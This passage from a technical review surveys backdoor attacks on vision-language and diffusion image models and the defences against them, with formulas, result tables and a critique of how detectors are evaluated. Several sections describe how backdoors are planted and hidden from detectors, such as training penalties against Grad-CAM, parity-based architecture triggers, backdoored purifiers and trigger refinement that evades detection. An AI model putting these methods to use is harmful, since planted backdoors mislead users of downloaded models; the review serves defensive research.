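$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

The matrix $J_i$ describes how the model's raw word scores change with token $i$, so $J_i\,\Delta e_i$ approximates the change in those scores when the token is removed. The matrix $F$ converts that change into an approximate Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new word probabilities. If the answer has several positions, the token's score is the sum of their contributions. Computing all the matrices would take a lot of computation, so DiSP estimates the token scores from random combinations of the outputs. One backward pass per combination gives an estimate for every visual token.

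DiSP next blanks out the highest-scoring 30% of tokens for the model LLaDA-V and the highest-scoring 50% for the model LaViDa. The backdoored model answers again without them. DiSP replaces the old answer in the training set with the new one but leaves the trigger in the picture. Further training on these pairs teaches the model to give normal answers when the trigger is present.

ASR for the three targets fell from 92.5–98.5% to at most 1% on LLaDA-V, and from 90–93.5% to at most 1.5% on LaViDa. Each test used 200 triggered pictures, so each picture accounts for 0.5 percentage points of ASR. LLaDA-V's average score on six benchmarks changed by no more than 0.25 points.

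Blanking tokens gives the model less of the image to work with. With 45% of tokens blanked, the backdoored models kept about 89% to 91% of their clean performance. This loss affects only the cleaning stage, since the final model receives the whole image.

Wan and colleagues also tested an idealised filter that removed every poisoned example before further training. The attack success rate was still between 74.5% and 95% on LLaDA-V, and between 0% and 59.5% on LaViDa. Training on clean examples alone often leaves the backdoor in place, and removing it requires training examples that pair the trigger with ordinary answers.

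Using the scores to choose which tokens to blank also matters, because the attack success rate stayed at 88% or higher when Wan and colleagues blanked random tokens. Both the attack and the defence trained only the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model, so a backdoor in other parts of the model could be harder to remove this way.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

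These defences rely on most of the trigger's influence being concentrated in a small part of the image. SentiNet is weak when it isn't. Chou and colleagues found that large, partly transparent patches could avoid detection while still fooling the classifier about 90% of the time. Sancdifi's strong pass has a similar weakness.

DiSP is an exception. It cut ASR from 93% to 0.5% when Wan and colleagues tested a trigger that blends a second picture into the entire image. DiSP blanks out 30% of the tokens, whereas each of Sancdifi's saliency maps marks 5% of the pixels. DiSP also needs to weaken the trigger only during cleaning, because further training then removes the backdoor from the model. The experiment does not show which difference matters more.

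TRIM can stop a trigger scattered in several pieces, because removing some of the pieces can be enough to break the pattern. It reduced ASR to 2% for one such trigger. TRIM is more vulnerable to several triggers that each work alone. If two patches both make the classifier predict "frog", repainting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so TRIM flags neither.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss triggers when removing any one of them has no effect. In their test with two patches, ASR was only 3.5%, so removing one patch probably did have an effect. RISE hides many parts of an image at once and would sometimes hide both patches, so it should be less prone to this failure.

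### Triggers on the main object

A small trigger can be easy to remove even when it is on the main object. Doan and colleagues put a sticker covering about 2% of the image in the middle of Belgian traffic signs. Februus reduced ASR to 0.12%, and the classifier then labelled 97% of the triggered signs correctly.

Larger triggers lower classification accuracy even when the defence finds them, because less of the object is left to guide the repainting. When a Post-it covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, Februus still reduced ASR to 1.9%, but the classifier labelled only 80.6% of the repainted signs correctly. Accuracy started to fall once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image.

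The attack by Arazzi and colleagues is an extreme case because it replaces the most important region with a pattern that resembles the target class. Removing the pattern could stop the attack, but the original object would still be missing, and a repainting model would have to guess the object from the background.

TRIM can also miss a trigger if the segmentation model treats the trigger and the object as one region, because TRIM never tests regions that exceed its area limit. It also drops some regions that lie mostly inside others, which could include a sticker on a sign, although in one example it tested the individual letters of a stop sign.

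Some triggers work only on certain objects, so their influence is harder to separate from the object's. Doan and colleagues trained a face recogniser to respond to a trigger only on 50 of 170 people. Februus cut ASR from 98% to 15%, a much smaller reduction than in its other tests, and only 84% of the cleaned images received the correct label. The classifier probably relies on the face and the trigger together, which would spread the saliency map over both. Removing a larger region could lower ASR further, but accuracy would also fall.

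SentiNet should struggle with these triggers for a different reason. It pastes the suspicious region onto pictures of many classes, but the trigger would change the model's prediction only for pictures from the source classes it was designed to work on.

### Triggers that barely change the saliency map

An attacker who knows about these defences can try to hide the trigger from the saliency map. Chou and colleagues tested this with adversarial patches, which fool a classifier that has no backdoor. They optimised the patches both to cause a wrong answer and to shrink the Grad-CAM region. Even at the best balance, the patches did both only about 10% of the time.

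Doan and colleagues gave the attacker more power by letting it train the classifier. They added a penalty to the training loss for any Grad-CAM response on triggered images:

$$\mathcal L(x,y)+\gamma\,b(x)\,\big\|L^c(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $L^c$ is the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, $b(x)$ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. On Belgian traffic signs, a weak penalty did not protect the trigger from Februus. A strong penalty reduced both ASR and ordinary accuracy, and lowered the classifier's average confidence to below 20%, which could alert a defender.

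These results suggest that hiding influence from Grad-CAM involves a large trade-off, but they cover only some ways of hiding it. The attackers in the SentiNet tests could not change the classifier's weights. Fang and Choromanska's attack on saliency maps left predictions largely accurate, so the trade-off is not always so large.

Changing the network's structure offers a way around Grad-CAM altogether. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, add a path that runs directly from the input image to a point near the classifier's output. The trigger changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The extra path multiplies the normalised pixel values by 10,000, rounds them to whole numbers $n_i$ and computes

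$$a=\exp\!\Big(\alpha\Big(\sum_i\frac{1+\cos(\pi n_i)}{2}-\beta\Big)\Big).$$

Each even value adds 1 to the sum and each odd value adds 0, so the sum counts the even values. The trigger makes almost all the values even. The output $a$ is close to zero, and the classifier works normally, until the sum exceeds the threshold $\beta$. Then $a$ becomes large and disrupts the prediction.

Grad-CAM cannot detect this path because the path joins the network after the last convolutional layer, so adding $a$ changes the class score but not the features or gradients that Grad-CAM uses. A user who inspects the network's structure could notice the extra path, so Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker distributes the model in a closed form.

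Cleaning a small region would also do little. If the threshold is 70% and about half the values in a repainted region are even by chance, the defender would have to repaint more than 60% of the image to switch off the trigger. Purifying the whole image should work much better, because a little noise is enough to scramble the pattern of odd and even values. A trigger that doesn't show up in the saliency map at all can therefore still be very easy to destroy.

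### A backdoor in the purifier

A downloaded diffusion purifier could itself contain a backdoor. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied purifiers that protect a clean classifier from adversarial examples. They used a faint pattern that fools classifiers but that an ordinary purifier removes. Their backdoored purifier preserves this pattern while still removing other adversarial noise.

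On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassified 11.6% of triggered images after a clean model purified them. Its error rate on ordinary purified images was 10.8%, so the trigger had almost no effect. With the backdoored purifier, it misclassified 81.7% of triggered images. In attacks targeting one particular class, the backdoored purifier raised ASR from 10.4% to 78.4%.

The backdoored purifier otherwise worked almost normally. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on clean images and from 86.3% to 84.5% on PGD adversarial examples. A user who tested the purifier on both would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

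The attacker does not need to know which classifier the purifier will protect. Li and colleagues designed the trigger with one network and attacked others, although ASR was only 35% against a vision transformer. Using a transformer as well when designing the trigger raised this to 57%. Poisoning the data that someone else uses to fine-tune a clean purifier also worked, with an ASR of 75% when 1% of the images contained the trigger. However, Zhou and colleagues report that DataElixir can work even with a diffusion model trained on poisoned data.

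These experiments concern adversarial noise, not triggers for a backdoored classifier. But someone who supplied both models could plausibly train the purifier to preserve the classifier's trigger. Blanking out a region before repainting it offers some protection because the repainting model does not receive the original pixels. The protection is incomplete because the attack on inpainting models by Li, Ma and Cheng puts a faint trigger in the part of the photograph that stays visible.

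Li and colleagues tested three countermeasures. One limited how far the purified image could differ from the input, but the attack success rate was still 85.6%, and accuracy on adversarial examples fell to 33.4%. The limit does not help because the harmful pattern is already in the input, and the attack succeeds if the purifier leaves it there.

Training the classifier on adversarial examples worked better. ASR fell to 22–28% when any wrong answer counted as a success, and to 8–12% when the attacker wanted a particular class. An attacker who prepared for this defence and used a stronger trigger raised those figures to 50–62% and 20–37%.

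The remaining countermeasure is to check the purifier before use. The defender adds heavy noise to clean images, lets the purifier restore them and measures how varied the classifier's labels are. A backdoored purifier may add the trigger to many of the restored images, which pushes their labels towards the target class. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored purifiers, the two groups' results differed clearly when the attacker had a target class, but overlapped when the attacker wanted any wrong label.

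A user could avoid downloading a tampered purifier by training one on trusted images. But Li and colleagues note that training a standard diffusion model on one large set of bedroom photographs takes more than two weeks on eight graphics cards.

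## Detecting backdoors inside diffusion models

Someone who cannot afford to train a diffusion model has to download one and decide whether to trust it. Some detectors search the model before use for a noise pattern that activates a backdoor. Others run alongside the model and check each prompt for signs of a trigger. Researchers have developed these approaches almost separately, and several kinds of trigger are not covered by either.

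### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

When a noise trigger is present, a backdoored model produces much the same image from any random noise. A defender can therefore search for a pattern that has this effect, a method called trigger inversion.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, add a candidate pattern $r$ to $N$ samples of noise, generate a picture from each, and use an image encoder to turn the pictures into feature vectors $z_i$. They then adjust $r$ to minimise

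$$\ell(r)=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)+\lambda\sum_i\big[\max(H_i-8.5,\,0)+\max(0.1-H_i,\,0)\big].$$

The term before $\lambda$ is small when the pictures look alike. The rest uses the entropy $H_i$ of each picture, which is low for a plain black square and high for random static. The entropy part is included because clean models also have patterns that make their outputs collapse, usually to something meaningless. An attacker's target is more likely to be a recognisable picture, with an entropy between the two limits. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a service could choose a black square as the target, and this search would move away from the real trigger.

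The defender flags the model if at least half of the pictures made with the recovered pattern are near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean models and 196 with backdoors from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. Accuracy was close to 100%, which also implies few false alarms, since almost half of the models were clean. The defender needs the model but no training images, and runs the search only once per model. Jiang and colleagues remove a backdoor by deleting the channels that respond to the recovered trigger, typically 1% to 2% of the total, and then fine-tuning the model.

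Elijah and TERD, the two earlier methods, look for traces of a backdoor in the denoising process as well as in the pictures. A BadDiffusion trigger $\delta$, for example, shifts the network's noise estimate by roughly $\delta/2$ at the noisiest step. Elijah searches for a pattern that causes such a shift, then checks whether the pictures generated with that pattern are unusually similar. TERD compares the results of denoising two different noise samples that contain the same candidate trigger. It uses its first estimate of the trigger to generate a likely target, then uses that target to improve the estimate. Finally, it classifies the model by how much the recovered trigger differs from ordinary noise.

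Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, found that both methods worked well only with high poison rates and simple triggers such as a white square. Their own method, PureDiffusion, gathers evidence from many denoising steps. They write the poisoned forward process in a form that covers several attacks:

$$x_t=a(t)\,x_{t-1}+b(t)\,\delta+\sqrt{c(t)}\,\epsilon .$$

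Each noising step adds a share $b(t)$ of the trigger, so the backdoored network must remove a corresponding share at each generation step. Elijah uses only the first of these shifts because the defender does not know the size of the others. Truong and Le describe three ways to estimate them, depending on the defender's access. A second loss assumes that two runs with the same trigger are shifted in a similar way, because both lead to the same picture. Truong and Le report near-perfect detection, including for complex triggers that earlier methods failed to detect.

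The same search can help an attacker. Some recovered triggers worked better than the originals. Refining a trigger this way raised ASR to nearly 100% and cut training time by a factor of up to 20. TooBad, a later attack by the same two researchers, evaded all three detectors with a faint trigger.

### Attention maps

Trigger inversion is much harder for text than for noise patterns, because words can't be adjusted gradually and there are too many possible phrases to try. Detectors for text triggers therefore check individual prompts.

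Cross-attention gives each word in a prompt its own map of the areas of the picture it influences. In an ordinary prompt such as "a dog next to a couch", "dog" and "couch" act mainly on different areas. A trigger that makes the model draw something unrelated can dominate the generation and make the words' maps look alike. T2IShield (2024) checks for this similarity. One version measures how far the maps differ from their average, and another also analyses how they vary together. Both need access to the model's internals and a full generation of 50 steps.

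This works when the backdoor replaces the whole picture. If it changes only one object or adds a patch in a corner, the other words keep their normal areas and the maps look ordinary. T2IShield's second version had an AUROC of 98% against a two-part VillanDiffusion trigger but 58% against EvilEdit, which changes one object. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%.

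Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, look for the affected area of the picture instead. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and average the compressed images in each group. The difference between the averages,

$$h_t=\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}},$$

shows where the trigger acts and how strongly. This is one of the closest equivalents of a saliency map for a backdoored generator, although it measures changes to the output rather than the influence of each input pixel. When the model generates a new picture, the method replaces the affected area with the corresponding part of a clean version and blurs the joins.

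In tests on BadT2I, an attack that poisons pairs of images and captions, the method removed a patch from every picture. But it is a repair method rather than a detector, because the defender must already know the trigger phrase, and could then delete it from the prompt instead. The published formulas also change each picture rather than the model's weights, so the backdoor appears to remain in the model.

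### Neurons that react to one word

NaviT2I measures how strongly the model reacts to each word. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, take a prompt $c$ and replace one word at a time with a blank, skipping common words such as "the". If $c_k$ is the prompt without word $k$, the word's score is

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\|\tau_\theta(c)-\tau_\theta(c_k)\|}.$$

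The numerator of $V_k$ adds up the changes in neuron activity across the network's layers. The denominator is the change in the encoded prompt, so an important word does not score highly just because removing it changes the meaning. The prompt's score is the highest $V_k$ divided by the average of the values outside the top quarter. A trigger usually stands out because it changes neuron activity far more than its meaning would justify.

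NaviT2I examines only the first denoising step. To justify this, Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and a clean prompt during generation. The picture followed whichever prompt the model received first, even when that prompt covered fewer of the steps. An average prompt in their tests has about six words to check, so the method needs about seven denoising steps. It took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. UFID, an earlier detector, generates four pictures from slightly altered prompts and checks whether they are too similar.

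They compared the methods on 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them triggered. The AUROC scores were:

| Attack | What the backdoor changes | T2IShield (second version) | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, prompt version | Whole picture | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, style version | Style | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-part trigger | Whole picture | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
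| VillanDiffusion, two-part trigger | Whole picture | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Adds a patch | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I, whole sentence | Adds a patch | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| Personal backdoor | One object | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

These scores make NaviT2I look more precise than it would be in use, because AUROC does not depend on the detection threshold the defender chooses. Zhai and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. They assume these scores are normally distributed, in which case about 11.5% of clean prompts would be flagged. In a later comparison by *BlackMirror*, NaviT2I flagged between 4% and 18% of clean prompts, averaging 9.3%.

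### Changes between denoising steps

Service providers may refuse to let an outside auditor inspect their model's neurons. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, therefore use only a log of the noise estimates that the model makes while generating a picture. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures how much the estimate changes from one step to the next:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}).$$

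This number follows a steady course for clean prompts but tends to jump when a trigger pulls the picture towards the target. The defender first runs 500 clean prompts to find the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step, then flags a later prompt as suspicious if its value exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any step checked. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. A fixed multiplier would cause either more false alarms or more missed triggers, because each extra step checked adds a chance of a false alarm.

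TNC-Detect averaged 86% accuracy over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 75% for NaviT2I. The largest gain was on a personal backdoor made with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new object from a few pictures. TNC-Detect's accuracy there was 75%, while NaviT2I's was 53%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues explain that this backdoor has little effect on the early denoising steps, which are the only ones NaviT2I examines. TNC-Detect needs about eight denoising steps on average.

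In one test by Wang and colleagues, an attacker trained the model to keep successive noise estimates similar, which made detection less accurate but also noticeably reduced picture quality. In another, detection became much worse when the user's guidance scale, which changes the size of the noise estimates, differed from the one in the clean log. An auditor therefore needs a separate set of clean measurements for each guidance scale. The detector also appears to check only about the first 60% of the steps, so it might miss Gungnir's style backdoor, which acts in the last steps. Wang and colleagues did not test it on that backdoor.

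Their repair method needs only one flagged prompt. A language model expands it into 100 variations, and a second, trusted image model shows what each picture should look like. Fine-tuning for about three minutes on one graphics card reduced average ASR from 85% to 1.5%. Average FID hardly changed, because quality fell in three of the four tests but improved in the fourth, where the backdoored model had been unusually poor.

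The method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (NDDL) also starts from clean prompts, but it learns to predict what the model will do next. At each step it summarises the attention maps, the partly denoised image and the noise estimate in a short list of numbers $r_t$. A small network $G_\theta$ predicts how that list will change, and the error is

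$$E_t=\frac1d\big\|r_{t+1}-r_t-G_\theta(r_t,t)\big\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages this error over short windows, such as five steps, and flags a prompt if any window's average is too high. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was between 97% and 99% for five attacks. NDDL can also replace words one at a time to find the trigger, and it recovered every word of a sentence-long trigger in 89% of cases. It needs full access to the model and has to follow most or all of a picture's generation.

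These studies differ on where a backdoor leaves its trace. Zhai and colleagues argue for the first step, while NDDL worked best on the middle steps and worst on the early ones. In the NDDL tests on BadT2I, noise features alone gave 59% accuracy, yet Wang and colleagues reached 91% to 94% on the same attack with noise estimates alone. The two detectors summarise the noise differently, so both results could be right. But they suggest that a trace that is clear in one measurement can be almost invisible in another, and that relying on a single step or kind of signal is risky.

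### Checking only prompts and pictures

Customers of online image generators usually do not have access to the model's weights or noise log. *BlackMirror* needs only the prompt, the picture and a way to request more pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times. The method keeps only the picture objects that appear in at least half of those lists. It then treats an object as suspicious if the prompt mentions it but the picture lacks it, or if the picture contains it unexpectedly.

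Most mismatches are not caused by a backdoor, since a model may add a tree to a park even if the prompt doesn't mention one. BlackMirror therefore removes correctly matched words from the prompt, generates five more pictures and uses the vision-language model to check whether each mismatch remains. If a mismatch persists with near certainty, BlackMirror flags the prompt. It checks for unexpected patches and styles in a similar way. Without the check on further pictures, the method raised false alarms on 93% of clean prompts.

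BlackMirror detected 95% of triggered prompts on average across eight attack settings and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones. UFID, which also needs no access to the model's internals, detected 80% and wrongly flagged 49%. The paper's text gives BlackMirror a false-alarm rate below 5% for attacks that replace an object, but its table lists 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

The false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look. Each test was supposed to include 100 clean prompts, which would make every rate a whole-number percentage. Rates such as 10.34% and 28.12% match 3 out of 29 and 9 out of 32, so the tests probably used far fewer prompts. With 3 false alarms in 29 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 26%.

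### Which triggers the detectors cover

Sorting these tests by the location of the trigger, and adding the detection tests from the attack papers, gives very uneven coverage:

| Location of the trigger | Detectors tested on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse, PureDiffusion | Good against simple triggers, poor against TooBad |
| Fixed character, word or phrase | T2IShield, UFID, NaviT2I, TNC-Detect, NDDL, BlackMirror | From guessing to 99% accuracy, depending on the attack and the study |
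| Meaning of the prompt | Four methods, including both versions of T2IShield | Flagged 2% to 26% of SemBD's triggered prompts |
| Input image | Elijah, TERD and DisDet, on BadRSSD's patch | Mostly failed |
| Control map | None of the detectors described here | No result |
| Style of the input picture | Elijah and TERD, on Gungnir | Detected none |

Tests on input images and control maps appear scarce in this literature, though not absent. In their survey of earlier work, Wang and colleagues mention DADet, a detector for models that take an image as input, which looks for outputs that are less varied than they should be. Reduced variety may be harder to use as a sign of a backdoor in a ControlNet, since an outline drawing makes the outputs resemble one another even without one.

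The gap also exists in the main benchmark. *BackdoorDM*, by Lin and colleagues, describes every attack with one loss:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{noise}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{utility}}.$$

The first two terms train the model to respond to triggers in the prompt and in the starting noise, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. No term covers a photograph, a mask or a control map. The benchmark lists the faint-trigger attack by Li, Ma and Cheng only among attacks on models without conditioning, although their paper also includes attacks on inpainting. The benchmark's four defences likewise cover only noise and text.

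Some existing detectors might work for ControlNet poisoning with few changes. In that attack, the generated image is unrelated to the prompt, and this mismatch should persist when the prompt changes but the control map doesn't. BlackMirror is therefore a natural candidate. TNC-Detect could also use the noise estimates if it had clean measurements made with ordinary control maps. NaviT2I is less promising because it removes words one at a time, and no word in the prompt triggers this backdoor.

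Zhai and colleagues also tried a trigger based on writing style, using prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible. The backdoor activated on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and on 16.3% of clean ones, so they did not count the attack as successful or calculate a detection score. They suggested that these models may be poor at detecting stylistic features of text. SemBD has since shown that a trigger based on meaning can work almost every time, so this failure is little reason to leave subtler text triggers out of future tests.

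### When the same detector gets different scores

Three papers tested some of the same detectors against EvilEdit and BadT2I. Their AUROC scores differ so much that they support different conclusions about which methods work:

| Detector and attack | NaviT2I paper | TNC-Detect paper | NDDL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 85.5% | 74.8% | 95.5% |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 51.2% and 57.8% | 53.6% and 50.1% | 85.8% |
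| T2IShield on BadT2I (invisible character) | 51.2% and 62.1% | 41.8% and 51.4% | 84.6% (may include sentence triggers) |
| UFID on EvilEdit | 42.7% | 49.5% | 62.2% |

Cells with two scores give one for each version of T2IShield. T2IShield does little better than guessing on these attacks in two of the papers, but fairly well in the third. The NDDL tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts written by real users, while the other two papers used version 1.4 and MS COCO captions. Those differences may explain some of the gap, but the papers do not test this.

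Detection scores also depend on which triggered prompts are tested. For EvilEdit and the personal backdoor, Zhai and colleagues kept only prompts that set off the backdoor. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful pictures, because a failed trigger doesn't produce one. But it also removes the prompts that probably leave the faintest traces, so the scores aren't comparable with those from a test that includes every triggered prompt.

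All these tests contain a far higher proportion of triggered prompts than a real service would receive. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 158 false alarms for every triggered prompt it detected, based on its average rates. NaviT2I would raise about 109, based on its average rates in the same comparison. Either could still help a defender choose which prompts to examine more closely, but blocking every flagged prompt would make the service very frustrating to use.

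A 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, separate from their study of trigger positions, suggests that weak evaluation is common in research on backdoor defences. It covered 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, mostly on classifiers. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The five most used attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden, and most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

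About 58% of the studies considered an attacker who knows about the defence, though Abad and colleagues write in the review's introduction that such tests almost never happen. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers and found that several defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or ruining accuracy on clean images.

Detectors for diffusion models may also be less accurate on newer generators. TNC-Detect's average accuracy fell from 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 79% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, although the second figure leaves out VillanDiffusion, the easiest attack to detect. On Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer, it reached 81% against BadT2I, while NaviT2I fell to 51%. However, Zhai and colleagues found that NaviT2I still detected Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with AUROC scores of 99.9% and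 82.8%. A detector can therefore work against one attack on a new type of model but fail against another.

### Damage to ordinary prompts

A backdoor can also damage the outputs for a small group of ordinary prompts with little effect on ASR or FID. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) calls this semantic drift.

They used Rickrolling to train a text encoder to produce black-and-white pictures when a special character appears in the prompt. Without that character, the model should have behaved normally. But when they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat", it produced a colour picture. The backdoor had damaged the model's response to direct requests for the attacker's target style.

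To measure the drift for a prompt $x$, they compared its encoding before and after the attack:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big).$$

They tested 120 prompts that mentioned the target style and 120 similar prompts with neutral words such as "photo". Average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones, compared with 3.2 times when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 times when it was a dog. These ratios do not measure how much the pictures changed, so a high ratio may not mean a visible fault. However, the colour picture of the cat shows that the damage can be obvious.

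Chen and Zhu explain the pattern with a local approximation. If $x_0$ is the encoder's input for the target and $x_0+\delta$ is a nearby prompt, the change $\Delta f$ caused by the attack is roughly

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\delta,$$

where $J$ describes how quickly the change grows with distance from the target. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target while trying to keep clean prompts in place. The target itself moves little, so the first term is small, but its neighbours have to make room for the triggered prompts. Their measurements fit this account, since the encoder had become more sensitive near the target and most of the movement was in a few directions.

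General tests miss this damage because very few of their prompts include the target. If 1% of the prompts in a test set are for black-and-white pictures, even complete failure on them barely changes the average score. Chen and Zhu argue that the encoder can stay distorted after defenders remove the trigger's effect. Defenders who have the original encoder could compare encodings for signs of a backdoor, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes encodings, so a difference alone would not prove that a model has one.

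### What a fair test would include

A fair test of a detector would include clean models as well as backdoored ones. Detectors for text triggers are usually tested for false alarms by giving clean prompts to a backdoored model, but most models that people download are presumably clean. The clean set should include honestly fine-tuned models. A model that draws a particular person's dog when given an invented name behaves much like one with a personal backdoor, and a detector that flags both would be of limited use to people who share such models.

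Detectors also need to be tested on enough clean prompts to support their claimed false-alarm rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 independent prompts, the true rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 prompts without a false alarm. Researchers could then compare detectors by how many triggers they catch at the same low false-alarm rate, both including and excluding triggered prompts that fail to set off the backdoor.

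The attacks should cover every location in the coverage table, with both obvious and faint triggers and a range of poison rates. In some, the attacker should know the detector and train against it, as Wang and colleagues did. Abad and colleagues also recommend reporting running times on the same hardware, which matters here because the slowest text detector in Zhai and colleagues' comparison took 27 times as long as the fastest.

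Lin and colleagues' benchmark also measures attacks by the share of triggered pictures that still show the rest of the prompt correctly. Researchers could use this to check whether detectors miss the attacks that change the picture least, as the results for EvilEdit suggest. The test for semantic drift needs prompts that ask for the target, or something close to it, without using the trigger. Researchers who plant their own backdoors know the target and can write these prompts in advance, but a defender with an unfamiliar model would have to try many styles and objects.
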